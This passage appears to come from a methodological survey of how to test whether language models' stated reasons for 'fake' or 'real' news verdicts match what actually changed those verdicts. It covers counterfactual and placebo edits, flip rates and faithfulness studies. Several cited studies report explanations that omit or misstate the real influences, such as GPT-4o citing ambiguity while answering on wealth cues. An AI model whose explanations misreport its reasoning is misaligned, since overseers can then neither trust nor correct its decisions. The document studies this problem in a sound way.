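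One false claim in the study quotes the tennis player Naomi Osaka in an interview after winning the 2024 Australian Open final. Osaka did not play in that final, which Aryna Sabalenka won against Zheng Qinwen. The model instead rejected the quotation because the tournament takes place in January and it was July, so Osaka would not be talking about a recent victory there. This reasoning is faulty, since a claim made in July can quote an interview given in January. A coder would still record a timeline signal behind a correct verdict, and a reader of the tally might conclude that the model is good at spotting impossible dates.

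Models give wrong reasons for correct verdicts much more often when the claim is false than when it is true. Yao and colleagues split the stories into 1,337 separate claims and had GPT-4o and GLM judge each one. With the models' randomness set to its minimum, 81 of the 84 correct verdicts with wrong reasoning concerned false claims. These made up 8.8% of the correct verdicts on false claims, compared with 0.7% for true claims. This is probably because a claim can be false in one respect while the model objects to another, whereas an explanation of a true claim often just confirms it, which leaves less room for a mistake. A tally that covers only fake articles therefore includes the correct verdicts whose reasons are most likely to be wrong.

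When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4o web search results for 697 claims, its correct verdicts with wrong reasoning rose from 5 to 11. In six of the 11, the search had found nothing; in four, the results were irrelevant; and in one, the model misused relevant evidence. GPT-4o also declined to assess far fewer claims, 112 instead of 315, and its wrong verdicts rose from 33 to 92.

More recent models can also correctly judge an answer faulty but give the wrong reason. In a pilot for *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Gemini was given only the citation from each of 24 faulty answers. It raised a complaint about every one, but gave the right reason for only 11. Counting any complaint as a success would have given it a perfect score. GPT-5 and other recent models also scored low in *MisSpans* (2026), where they had to mark the false passages in fake news stories.

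Even reasons that are not wrong may add nothing. Wang, Miao and colleagues took explanations for correct verdicts, deleted one step at a time, and measured how confident a small model, Qwen3-4B, was in the verdict after each deletion. For about 43% of the steps, deletion made the small model more confident, and most of the other deletions had almost no effect. This test measures how the text affects a different model, so it does not show what produced the original verdict. But it suggests that a tally giving every stated reason equal weight will include many that add little.

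A model can also give a good reason with a wrong verdict. GPT-4o said it was false that Sabalenka was the second seed at the 2024 Australian Open, but then explained that she was ranked second and that seeding generally follows the rankings, and concluded that the claim was accurate. A coder who looked only at the verdict would record this explanation as a reason for "false".

Test sets with planted falsehoods make wrong reasons easier to find, because the researchers know what they changed. For each "fake" verdict, a checker can record whether the explanation names the planted falsehood, another genuine flaw, or something that is not a flaw. For the Super Bowl article, an explanation might cite the Three Stooges' performance (the planted falsehood), cite the archive called NALEE (another genuine flaw), or wrongly complain that no marching bands played (not a flaw).

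The second outcome matters for the finding that invented authorities make fakes easier to catch. If Gemini caught such an article only because it did not recognise the archive, it would probably miss the same false claim in an article that cited no archive.

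## Testing by edits whether a stated signal moved the verdict

A researcher can check whether the archive mattered by deleting NALEE from the Super Bowl article, changing nothing else, and asking Gemini for a new verdict. If the answer changes from "fake" to "real", the archive probably contributed to the original verdict. If it doesn't change, the explanation may have cited a detail that did not affect the verdict.

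A *counterfactual edit* changes one feature of an article and holds the rest fixed. The *flip rate* is the share of articles whose verdict changes after the edit. Edits can expose influences that explanations leave out. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a model classified whether one sentence followed from another. Adding the word "grayish" moved the model from 99.8% confidence in "neutral" to 93.8% confidence in "entailment" (the second sentence follows), but its new explanation did not mention the word.

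### Running the test

1. Ask the model for a verdict and an explanation for each original article, and code the explanation.
2. Make four copies of the article, each with an edit to one signal: style, source, timeline or fact.
3. Make a fifth copy with a *placebo edit*, a paraphrase that should not change the verdict.
4. Run the original and the five copies in one session, several times each, with the same prompt and settings.
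5. Subtract the placebo's flip rate from each signal's flip rate, and compare the result with how often the explanations named that signal.

A new verdict on an edited text could differ from one stored months ago because of the edit, changes to the model, or chance. Taking the majority answer from several runs of each version of the text reduces the effect of chance.

### Editing one signal at a time

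The tap-water article has a flaw of each kind, so it can illustrate all four edits.

| Signal | Edit | What the edit can disturb | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Change the headline to "Tap water shortens sleep, study finds" | Claims can become weaker, and details or typing errors can disappear | List the claims in both versions and compare them |
| Source | Replace the invented institute with a real one | The real institute never published the study, so the edit adds a false claim | Also try a version that names no institute |
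| Timeline | Change 29 February 2023 to 28 February | The new date can clash with a weekday, another date or a real event | Check the new date against a calendar and the rest of the article |
| Fact | Change Norway's population from 25 million to 5.5 million | Percentages elsewhere may no longer add up, and some edits make a fake article true | Recalculate related figures and record whether the correct verdict has changed |

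A style edit can easily change the claim too. "Study links tap water to poor sleep" is calmer than the original headline, but it also changes a causal claim to one about correlation. In a similar style edit, Lai rewrote entertainment articles as hard news while keeping their core claims.

Dates are harder to edit in articles about real events. The first Super Bowl took place on 15 January 1967, so changing that date in an article would add a factual error, and a flipped verdict could be a response to either the error or the timeline. The researcher should edit a date that outside records do not establish, or leave the article out of the timeline test.

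Tests that edit facts should separate side details from the central claim. Correcting Norway's population leaves the tap-water story fake. Removing the Three Stooges from the halftime show could make the Super Bowl story true, and then the verdict should change. Both results are informative, but averaging them would mix a test of minor details with a test of whether the model can recognise the main falsehood.

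These edits repair flaws in articles that the model judged fake. For articles it judged real, the researcher can add flaws instead and report the results separately. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), a study of models that score other models' answers, found that adding a feature and removing it can have substantially different effects.

Replacing a detail is often safer than deleting it, because a model may infer the missing information. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) deleted a medical question's statement that the patient was anorexic. This had little effect on the answers, possibly because the question still described her refusing meals and calling herself fat.

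A language model can write the edits, but people should check a sample for coherence, completeness and unwanted changes. Matton and colleagues inspected 50 edited questions from each of two tasks and found errors in 6% of one sample and 10% of the other. One edit deleted the word "man" but left "he" and "his" in the text. A similar mistake in a news article would be changing a date in the headline but leaving the old one in the last paragraph.

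### Why the test needs a placebo

Models sometimes change their answers after any edit, even one that preserves the meaning. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions where it should not matter. A small DeepSeek model changed its answer 14.9% of the time after the swap and 14.1% of the time after a paraphrase of one sentence. The difference was well within what chance would produce, so the 14.9% rate is not by itself evidence of gender bias.

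The placebo should change about as much text as the edit it is compared with. In a test by Yang and colleagues, the answer to one question flipped 6% of the time when they paraphrased 5% of a medical case and 14% of the time when they paraphrased 60%. A date edit may change one word and a style edit half the article, so the two need different placebos.

Style edits are especially likely to seem to have a large effect when the placebo edit changes too little text. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues added exclamation marks and words such as "really" and "very" to medical cases. On one question, this flipped a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers 10 percentage points more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but only 2 points more often than a paraphrase of matching length. For news, the placebo should reword as much of the article as the style edit does, while keeping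 the article's tone.

Rerunning the unchanged article is not a substitute for comparing the edit with a paraphrase. Yang and colleagues compared edits with repeated runs in 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and 14 showed an effect beyond the random variation between runs. Twelve of those 14 effects disappeared when they compared the edits with a paraphrase instead.

They also checked that their method could detect a known effect. When they swapped a patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. Raising the patient's age by one year had almost no effect on the answers. A news study could run similar checks by reversing a well-known fact at the centre of a real article, which should flip most "real" verdicts, and by changing the number of participants in a survey from 4,000 to 4,010, which should flip hardly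 any.

Paraphrases are imperfect placebos because they can alter the meaning slightly. These changes raise the placebo flip rate and make the signal edits look weaker by comparison, so a net effect near zero does not prove that a signal had no influence.

### An example with 400 articles

For signal *k*, the stated rate is the share of explanations that give the signal as a reason for the verdict:

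*S_k* = explanations that name signal *k* / all explanations

The net effect is the flip rate after editing the signal, *F_k*, minus the placebo flip rate, *F_0*:

*E_k* = *F_k* − *F_0*

As an example with invented figures, suppose a researcher tests 400 articles, each of which can be edited for all four signals. For simplicity, the researcher uses the same placebo for every signal, and it flips 6% of the verdicts.

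| Signal | Stated rate | Flip rate | Net effect | Rank by stated rate | Rank by net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | 80% | 12% | 6 points | 1 | 3 |
| Source | 45% | 18% | 12 points | 2 | 1 |
| Style | 20% | 15% | 9 points | 3 | 2 |
| Timeline | 10% | 9% | 3 points | 4 | 4 |

Facts are the most common reason in the explanations, but editing the source changes the most verdicts. Editing the style also has a larger net effect than editing the facts, although style appears as a reason only a quarter as often as facts do.

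Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two orders agree. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The differences in rank are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so their squares add up to 6, and for four signals:

correlation = 1 − (6 × 6) / (4 × (4² − 1)) = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4

A correlation of 0.4 is weak evidence of agreement, because nine of the 24 possible orders of four signals would give a correlation at least that high. The result also depends heavily on the placebo. If a paraphrase as extensive as the style edit flipped 11% of verdicts instead of 6%, the net effect of style would fall from 9 points to 4. Fact would then rank second, and the correlation would rise to 0.8.

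Researchers should also report intervals for the net effects. The timeline edit flipped 36 verdicts and the placebo flipped 24. If ten articles flipped under both, the 95% interval for the 3-point difference would run from about 0 to 6. Researchers can calculate such intervals by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing many random samples from the 400 articles, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference each time. They should keep each article's results together, as Yang and colleagues did when they used this method.

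Even with precise estimates, the ranking depends on how strong each edit is. The source edit may replace an article's only source, while the fact edit corrects one figure out of a dozen. A small net effect for facts could therefore mean that the model relied on the other eleven figures.

### Comparing explanations article by article

Researchers can avoid the problem of unequal edits by applying the same edit to every article, then comparing articles whose explanations named the signal with those whose explanations did not. If explanations describe individual verdicts, style edits should flip verdicts more often where the explanation named style.

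In the example, 80 explanations named style, and the style edit flipped 14 of those verdicts, or 17.5%. It also flipped 46 of the other 320, or 14.4%. The difference is about 3 points, with a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 9:

1.96 × √(0.175 × 0.825 / 80 + 0.144 × 0.856 / 320) ≈ 0.09

Knowing that an explanation named style does little to help predict whether the style edit would change the verdict. The true difference could be anywhere from about −6 to 12 points, so a moderate link is still possible. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 3,700 articles with the same proportions.

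The researcher should split the placebo results in the same way, because explanations may mention style more often when the verdict is a close call, and close calls flip more easily after any edit. If the placebo flipped 5 of the 80 verdicts and 19 of the 320, subtracting those rates would still leave a difference of about 3 points. Including only articles with noticeable stylistic cues also helps. Otherwise, a difference could arise just because sober articles have no style to mention and little to edit.

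Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) show in *The Probabilities Also Matter* why it isn't enough to check that explanations mention influential details. They inserted random words into questions and recorded whether Llama 2 70B's explanations mentioned them. The explanations omitted fewer of the words that had changed the answer on multiple-choice questions about common sense (24.1%) than on pairs of sentences (29.3%). But the common-sense explanations tended to repeat much of the question, including words that had made no difference. The correlation between a word's effect and its mention was 0.083 for those questions and 0.411 for the sentence pairs.

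### How Matton and colleagues compare explanations with effects

Matton and colleagues score faithfulness separately for each question. A model first lists the concepts in the question, such as the ages and genders of two job candidates, and writes versions of the question that change or remove one concept. The researchers then collect 50 responses to each version and calculate two numbers for each concept.

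The *causal effect* is the distance between the model's answers before and after the edit. If *Q* gives the probability of each answer to the original question and *P* the probability after the edit, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(answer) × log(*P*(answer) / *Q*(answer))

The measure is zero if the probabilities stay the same. A fall in the probability of "fake" from 90% to 80% would give about 0.04, and a fall from 90% to 50% about 0.51. If a concept has several edited versions, its causal effect is the average across them.

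The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason for the answer. It resembles the stated rate *S_k*, but is calculated over repeated answers to one question. The faithfulness score is the Pearson correlation, across the question's concepts, between this share and the concept's effect on the answer. The score is high when the explanations cite influential concepts often and the others rarely.

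A question usually has fewer than ten concepts, too few for a stable correlation, so Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that shares information between questions. They still measure agreement within each question and then average across questions, because pooling all the concepts could produce a high correlation even if every explanation ranked its own concepts wrongly. This could happen if some questions have both larger effects and more mentions than others.

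They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 medical questions. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals, the ranges that have a 90% probability of containing the true score under their statistical model.

| Model | Social questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
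| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The explanations contain some information about what influenced the answers, but the intervals overlap too much to show which model is most faithful. All three models are now old. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by comparing the order in which they listed three features with the features' measured importance. The average correlations ranged from 0.014 to 0.755, depending on the model, the task and the measure of importance.

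Results for individual questions can reveal patterns that an average hides. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was "generally incompetent". GPT-4o almost always answered that it could not tell. Its explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had a causal effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When an edit removed the information about wealth, GPT-4o often chose the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training made GPT-4o avoid judging people by social group, while its explanations mentioned only the ambiguity of the question.

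On five social questions with a clear answer in the text, such as who stayed in the car, all three models scored 0.95. Explanations of news verdicts might likewise be more faithful when they cite an impossible date than when they cite a vague sense that a story is unreliable, though five questions are too few to tell.

The method has no placebo edit, so random variation and sensitivity to wording can raise the measured effects, especially for concepts whose edits change more of the text. A news study could keep the within-question correlation but subtract the effect of a matching paraphrase from each causal effect.

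### Unnatural text and unwanted changes

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that edited text may be unnatural, or may contain patterns that a model reacts to instead of the intended change. The model may even refuse to answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that applying Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer cases produced patients with medically inconsistent features. It instead compares real cases that differ in at most two recorded features. This is easy with patient records but difficult with news, because two articles rarely differ in so few ways.

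It can be hard to decide what else should change when one detail is edited. If an edit moves an interview from 2023 to 2013, the president's name may have to change too. *LIBERTy* (2026) found that edits written by language models reflect rough assumptions about what else should change. The simplest solution is to choose edits that require no further changes.

Reber and colleagues offer another remedy for unintended changes in style, which is to rewrite the text twice. They gave a scoring model a film review full of typing errors, then had GPT-4o rewrite the review so that it no longer started with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the errors, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would wrongly suggest that the first letter mattered. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to start with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Because both rewrites were free of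 errors, comparing them correctly showed that the first letter had no effect.

A researcher could similarly rewrite a sensational article in a sober style, rewrite the result in a sensational style, and compare the verdicts on the two rewrites. This works if rewriting causes the same unwanted changes in both directions and their effect adds to that of style. The second condition is doubtful for flips in the verdict, since a small change is more likely to flip a verdict that is already close. The method is therefore better for measuring changes in the model's confidence than changes in its yes/no verdict.

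### Changes in confidence

A flip rate counts an edit that moves the probability of "fake" from 49% to 51% and ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%, as Siegel and colleagues point out in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They use the *total variation distance* instead:

TVD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × Σ |*P*(answer) − *Q*(answer)|

With only two possible verdicts, this distance equals the change in the probability of "fake", so the two edits would score 0.02 and 0.48. The distance can't be negative, and random variation adds to it, so researchers should subtract the placebo's average distance here too.

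Yang and colleagues found a gender effect that they would have almost missed by counting only changed answers. They asked Qwen3-32B whether biographies described professors or nurses. Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but changing a man to a woman consistently shifted the model's scores towards "nurse".

Some providers do not reveal these probabilities, but a researcher can estimate them by running each version, say, 20 times and taking the share of "fake" verdicts.

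### Signals that interact or duplicate one another

Editing one signal at a time misses the effects of combinations. For example, a sensational tone may make a model more likely to call an article fake only when the source is also unfamiliar. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises earlier tests, including Matton and colleagues', for this reason. Researchers can address this by also editing signals in pairs. In the 400-article example, source and style have net effects of 12 and 9 points. If editing both had a net effect of 33 points, the combination would account for the 12 points beyond the sum of the separate effects. Four signals make six pairs, so a researcher with a limited budget might test only the pairs that often appear together in explanations.

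Signals can also duplicate one another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a minimal system that produces an output if either of two components is active, and an input that activates both. Switching off only one component doesn't change the output. Similarly, an impossible date and a nonexistent institute might each be enough for a "fake" verdict. Correcting only one would not flip the verdict, so both signals would appear to have no effect when tested one at a time.

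Editing both flaws together can reveal this. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a similar analysis by planting invented words in a classifier's training data, so that the researchers knew which words were enough alone, which duplicated one another and which worked only as a pair. The statistical pattern expected for each type appeared in every case of duplication, but in only 35% to 38% of single-word cases and 3% to 6% of pair cases. The test therefore supported the analysis only for duplicates.

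Another check is to start with an article the model judges real and add one flaw at a time. If the impossible date alone changes the verdict to "fake", it is sufficient for that article, even if removing it from an article with other flaws changes nothing. *Necessary or Sufficient?* shows that tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree about an explanation. For Claude Sonnet 5's recommendations of advisers, the order of the cited features had a correlation of 0.571 with their necessity but only 0.273 with their sufficiency.

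Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model's memory can also duplicate a signal. If the model learned in training that a story was a hoax, it may answer "fake" regardless of the article's date, source or tone. This is another reason to use stories that first appeared after the model's training data ended.

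## What edits to style, source, dates and facts have shown

Lai had a model rewrite 50 true celebrity stories in the style of hard news. GPT-5.2 judged 16 of the rewrites fake, compared with 11 of the originals. If it had rejected the originals because they read like gossip, it should have rejected fewer of the rewrites. The sample is small and the rewriting changed more than the tone, but Lai also coded the reasons models gave for such errors, so those reasons can be roughly compared with the effects of the edits. Most experiments that vary a story's style, source, dates or facts record only the verdicts.

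### Celebrity news in a sober tone

Lai investigated why some models label true entertainment news as fake. The test used 1,421 entertainment articles and 379 hard-news articles, all real and from GossipCop. The table shows how often each model judged them fake.

| Model | Entertainment | Hard news | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.5% | 7.4% | 10.1 (6.8 to 13.4) |
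| GPT-5.2 | 20.9% | 12.1% | 8.8 (4.9 to 12.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.2 (−1.2 to 1.5) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2 (−0.8 to 1.2) |

Either tone or subject could have produced the two large gaps, because Lai's definition of entertainment gossip combined them. A story had to be about celebrities or private life and use vivid or narrative language. A story about Katy Perry and Orlando Bloom on holiday in the Maldives counted as entertainment, while one about the toxicology report on the singer Prince counted as hard news.

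The rewriting was an attempt to separate tone from subject. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced the new versions, and all four models judged them alongside the originals.

| Model | Originals judged fake | Rewrites judged fake | Changed from fake to real | Changed from real to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 | 16 | 2 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

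Lai concludes that style alone does not explain the gap, which is probably right for GPT-5.2. If tone accounted for the whole gap, the rewriting should have cut the model's errors from 11 to about six, but they rose. The rise may be chance, since seven verdicts changed one way and two the other, and nine tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven 18% of the time.

The result for DeepSeek is less conclusive. If tone explained DeepSeek's whole gap, its errors should have fallen from five to about two, a change hard to distinguish from chance in so small a sample. Its verdicts were also unstable. When Lai reran the 249 entertainment articles that DeepSeek had wrongly judged fake, using the same prompt and a temperature of 0 (the least random setting), 94 of the verdicts (37.8%) changed. At that rate, about two of DeepSeek's five errors would have disappeared without any rewriting,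 so the three that did disappear are not evidence that the new style helped.

The rewriting also removed information. The average article shrank from 231 words to 139 and kept only about half of its named people, places and organisations. A model may well be more likely to classify a celebrity story as fake when it no longer names the spokesperson who confirmed it, and this could have offset any benefit from the calmer tone. Testing a third version, cut to the same length but still written as gossip, would show whether the missing details mattered.

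A change of prompt had a clearer effect than the change of style. Lai told DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker with expertise in entertainment journalism and should judge the article only on its specific claims. This prompt corrected 77 of the 155 errors that remained after the rerun. DeepSeek also caught 53.9% of 347 fake entertainment articles with the new prompt, compared with 51.3% with the old one, so it had not simply become more lenient. Some of the 77 verdicts would probably have changed on another run of the plain prompt, though, so the new prompt itself probably accounts for fewer than 77 corrections. In a small pilot with GPT-5.2, it corrected only three of 33 errors and introduced seven new ones.

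The corrections do not show which signal caused the original errors, because a model that focuses on specific claims may give less weight to the tone, the subject or both.

### What the models said about those stories

Lai coded the rationales for 85 false positives, 60 from DeepSeek and 25 from GPT-5.2. In 29 of them, the main reason was that private life can't be verified. Another 21 showed distrust of entertainment journalism as a genre, and six combined both reasons. These 56 make up 65.9% of the total. The other 29 were unclear or gave different reasons.

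These reasons broadly agree with the results of the rewriting. A romance or a family quarrel is just as private when a reporter describes it soberly, so a model that rejects articles because of their subject should reject both the original and the rewrite. GPT-5.2 rejected both versions of a report about legal filings involving the Kardashian family. DeepSeek rejected the original version of an article but accepted the rewrite, which fits an explanation based on style.

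However, the method itself partly produces this agreement. Lai's scheme had no category for style, so a complaint about breathless writing would have counted as distrust of the genre or as "other". Lai also describes distrust of the genre as especially visible where changing the style left the verdict unchanged, which suggests that the result of the edit may have influenced the coding. One person coded the whole convenience sample, and Lai warns against treating the percentages as estimates for false positives in general.

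The same data could support a better comparison. The 60 DeepSeek cases are 30 errors that the fact-checker prompt corrected and 30 that it did not. Lai suggests that the prompt works less well on stories about intimate life, but the published table breaks down the codes only by model. If private-life rationales were much more common among the uncorrected errors, the codes would help predict which errors the prompt corrects.

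### Fake news in the style of CNN

Style affected older detectors much more. In 2023, Wu and colleagues had a language model rewrite fake articles in the style of CNN and real articles in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid. They tested 13 detectors on three collections of news, and every detector did worse on the rewritten articles. LLaMA2-13B, an early open model from Meta, had the largest drop, with its F1 score falling from 71.0 to 32.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. That is a drop of 38 points, or more than half of the original score, though the paper's summary calls it a 38% decrease.

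GPT-3.5 lost between 17 and 27 points, depending on the collection. Detectors trained on labelled news lost from under 3 points to almost 32. The smaller losses were mostly on GossipCop, the collection Lai later used.

These models are long out of date, and the experiment did not isolate style. The prompt named a publisher, so a rewritten article could have gained cues to its source, such as the phrases a CNN reporter uses to introduce an official. Fake articles were also made more polished and true ones more lurid, and a single F1 score cannot show which change caused the detectors' errors. Lai's rewriting covered only true stories and made them more sober, so the two experiments do not contradict each other.

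Some newer detectors try to remove style before classifying an article. *FACTGUARD* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract the topic and main events from each article, then trained a smaller model on the results. On GossipCop, a classifier given only the extracted content reached a macro F1 of 0.769, compared with 0.765 for one given the full article. On Weibo21, the collection of Chinese social media posts, the scores were 0.690 with the extracted content and 0.768 with the full text.

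The extraction therefore didn't hurt performance on English celebrity news, but it lost something useful from the Chinese posts. That could be style or facts that the extracting model left out, especially as He and colleagues used a different model for each language. Their complete system also takes the original text as input, and removing that text lowered the score from 0.801 to 0.718 on Weibo21 and from 0.805 to 0.773 on GossipCop. These scores are for ordinary test articles, so they don't show how well the system would detect fakes rewritten in the style of CNN.

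The GossipCop result is a reason not to infer a detector's methods from its accuracy. Two classifiers scored almost the same on that dataset, although one had access to the style and the other had very little access to it.

### A website's reputation and its content

Loru and colleagues asked six language models to rate 2,286 news websites as reliable or unreliable, and compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites. They gave the models the text of each homepage and told them to judge only its contents. The keywords the models gave for reliable sites often concerned neutrality, transparency and factual reporting.

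Loru and colleagues then withheld the page and supplied only the web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. They suggest that the models may be recalling associations from training more than evaluating the page's content.

The scores show that an outlet's reputation would have been enough for most of the ratings, but not that the models did not use the page when they had it. Suppose a model rates 1,000 sites and gets 770 right from the address and 790 right with the page. The page may have corrected 20 ratings and changed no others, or it may have corrected 120 and made 100 correct ones wrong. The score rises by two percentage points either way, but the page changes 2% of the ratings in the first case and 22% in the second. Comparing the ratings site by site would show which happened.

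Even identical ratings would leave some doubt, because the address and the page often support the same rating, as when a well-known conspiracy site has a homepage full of conspiracy theories. Cases where the two conflict are more informative. A researcher could take the homepage of a respected newspaper, remove the newspaper's name, and present it under the address of a notorious site. The rating would then have to follow either the address or the page. Websites launched after the model's training data ended would also help, because the model could not have learned their reputations.

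The keywords could also be tested this way. The address-only prompt still included the instruction to give keywords "from the webpage" that had determined the rating, although the models had no page. If a model gives much the same keywords with and without the page, a word like "neutrality" probably reflects the model's associations with the outlet, whatever the homepage contains.

Loru and colleagues also asked 50 Italian volunteers and agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash to each choose five criteria from a list of six and rank them by importance. Both groups nearly always put factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently placed ownership transparency, meaning whether a site discloses who owns and funds it, in its top three. The volunteers rarely chose it and often put it last. They gave more weight to two matters of style, manipulative language and professional writing.

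Such a ranking is a policy stated before anyone had looked at a site, and it may not match what determines a rating. Gemini's preference for ownership transparency would be easy to test by adding an ownership statement to a page that lacks one, or deleting one from a page that has it, and comparing the final ratings.

The cleanest way to test the effect of a source is to keep the text and change only the name attached to it. Lai cites one such experiment, Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), which found that models' judgments shift systematically when the attributed source changes. If a model rejects a text because of its supposed author but its explanation criticises the argument or the tone, a tally of its stated reasons will not show the source's influence.

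### Real events in a false order

A timeline experiment needs to control both what is true and what the text claims. In *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues did this by generating articles from dated events in Wikipedia. Of their articles, 10,390 present the events in chronological order, 10,391 are true stories with flashbacks, and 9,925 are fakes that only rearrange the events.

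Of the articles, 67.7% are true, so a program that always answered "real" would be right that often. Five of the 12 existing detectors tested scored within 1.5 points of that. The best of the 12 reached 81.9%, and SheepDog, which Wu and colleagues built to disregard style, reached 81.6%. The researchers' own system, DelSA, compares the order of events in the article with the order in evidence it retrieves from Wikipedia. It reached 89.2%.

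The detectors scored above 80%, which is odd because they never look up a date. They may have noticed contradictions inside the articles, or the rearranging may have left traces in the wording that they learned to recognise during training. A second test supports the idea that they learned something specific to this collection. When the researchers trained the detectors on two other news collections and tested them on this one, SheepDog fell to 64.3%, the best of the existing detectors to 66.4% and DelSA to 69.7%. DelSA's score is only two percentage points better than always answering "real", though the researchers present it as a sign that its method still works on a kind of fake it has never seen.

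None of the 12 detectors is a current general-purpose model answering a plain prompt, so the results don't show how often such a model would detect a false chronology or mention it. The collection would be well suited to testing this. A model that checks the order of events should reject the rearranged articles and accept the flashbacks, and its explanations should cite the order as a problem only in the rearranged ones. A model that also cites the order as a problem in flashbacks is probably reacting to the way the story is told.

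Deleting a date is simpler than rearranging events, but models can often answer correctly without the date. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) removed the year from questions that ended with one, such as "in 2019". Each model still correctly answered between 51% and 61% of the questions it had got right with the year included. The other details were often enough to identify the event or support a good guess. Moving the year to the front of the question, which should make no difference, raised the number of correct answers by up to 5%.

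Replacing a date can also leave a model's answer unchanged. When Wallat and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, who was prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, it correctly named Nawaz Sharif, but it gave the same name for 1970, 1995 and 2010. The study tested older models on short questions, but for news too, an unchanged verdict after a date edit has at least two possible explanations. The model may have inferred the original date from the rest of the article, or it may not have used dates at all.

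### Evidence from before and after the event

Another way to test the role of time is to keep the claim unchanged and limit the evidence by date. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collected 737 news events from November 2025 and used OpenAI's o4-mini to write 4,392 claims about them. Roughly a third were true, a third false and a third ambiguous, meaning nobody could verify them. Models judged each claim using the titles, sources and dates of web pages, with evidence that stopped three days before the event, on the day of the headline, or three days after it.

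The researchers scored the answers against two sets of labels. One gives the final status of each claim, and the other gives the best answer the evidence allowed at the time, which is often "ambiguous". The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.2.

| Evidence up to | Accuracy against the final status | Accuracy against what the evidence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Three days before | 47.6% | 80.7% |
| Day of the headline | 76.3% | 76.3% |
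| Three days after | 77.3% | 77.3% |

The rise from 47.6% to 76.3% shows that the new evidence changed many verdicts. With early evidence, GPT-5.2 scored 80.7%, but a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, because that share of the claims was ambiguous at that point. On macro F1, which gives the rarer answers equal weight, GPT-5.2 scored 0.64 and that program would score about 0.30, so GPT-5.2 did identify some of the few claims that the early evidence could settle.

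Xu and colleagues also tested whether models rely on memorised names. They replaced the people and organisations in each claim and its evidence with invented ones, so that "Trump" might become "Wannetta". A model that works from the evidence should still give the same verdict. Llama-3.1-8B changed 5.3% of its verdicts. After the researchers deliberately trained it on the benchmark's answers, it changed 39.2%. With the latest evidence, this trained version was 96.5% accurate on the original names and 82.7% accurate on the invented ones.

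This shows that the test can detect memorised answers when researchers have planted them. It is less clear how much ordinary models depend on remembered names. The paper reports that only 1.5% of Qwen3-30B's verdicts changed, but the model's accuracy moved by at least five points in every condition, which requires at least 5% of its verdicts to change. An unusual name could also affect a verdict for reasons unrelated to memory. Comparing two sets of invented names would show how much verdicts vary with the choice of name alone.

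### True stories from after training

A text-only model may judge a true story fake because the events happened after its training data ended. LiveFact cannot show how often this happens, because it always supplies some evidence, but *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) suggests how the error could arise. The study used 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to look for the dates at which models' answers became sharply worse. The models were instructed to write "I don't know" if they did not know the answer.

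Many models declined to answer more often once the questions went beyond their training data. The share of questions that Grok-4 declined rose from 6.5% to 77.0%. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, it rose only from 5.9% to 32.2%. That model's average accuracy score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 out of 2, so it was often giving wrong answers to questions it should have declined. A model allowed to answer only "real" or "fake" cannot decline, so it may judge by plausibility and reject true but surprising news.

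Models can also be wrong about when their training data ended. According to Pęzik and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b gave the date as September 2021, while OpenAI's documentation lists July 2024, and the model's answers became much worse from September 2023. Grok-4 gave a date about a year too early. If a model treats the end of its training data as the present, it may mistake an accurate date in a recent article for a future date. It would then call the date impossible in its explanation, and a coder would record a timeline signal based on the model's error.

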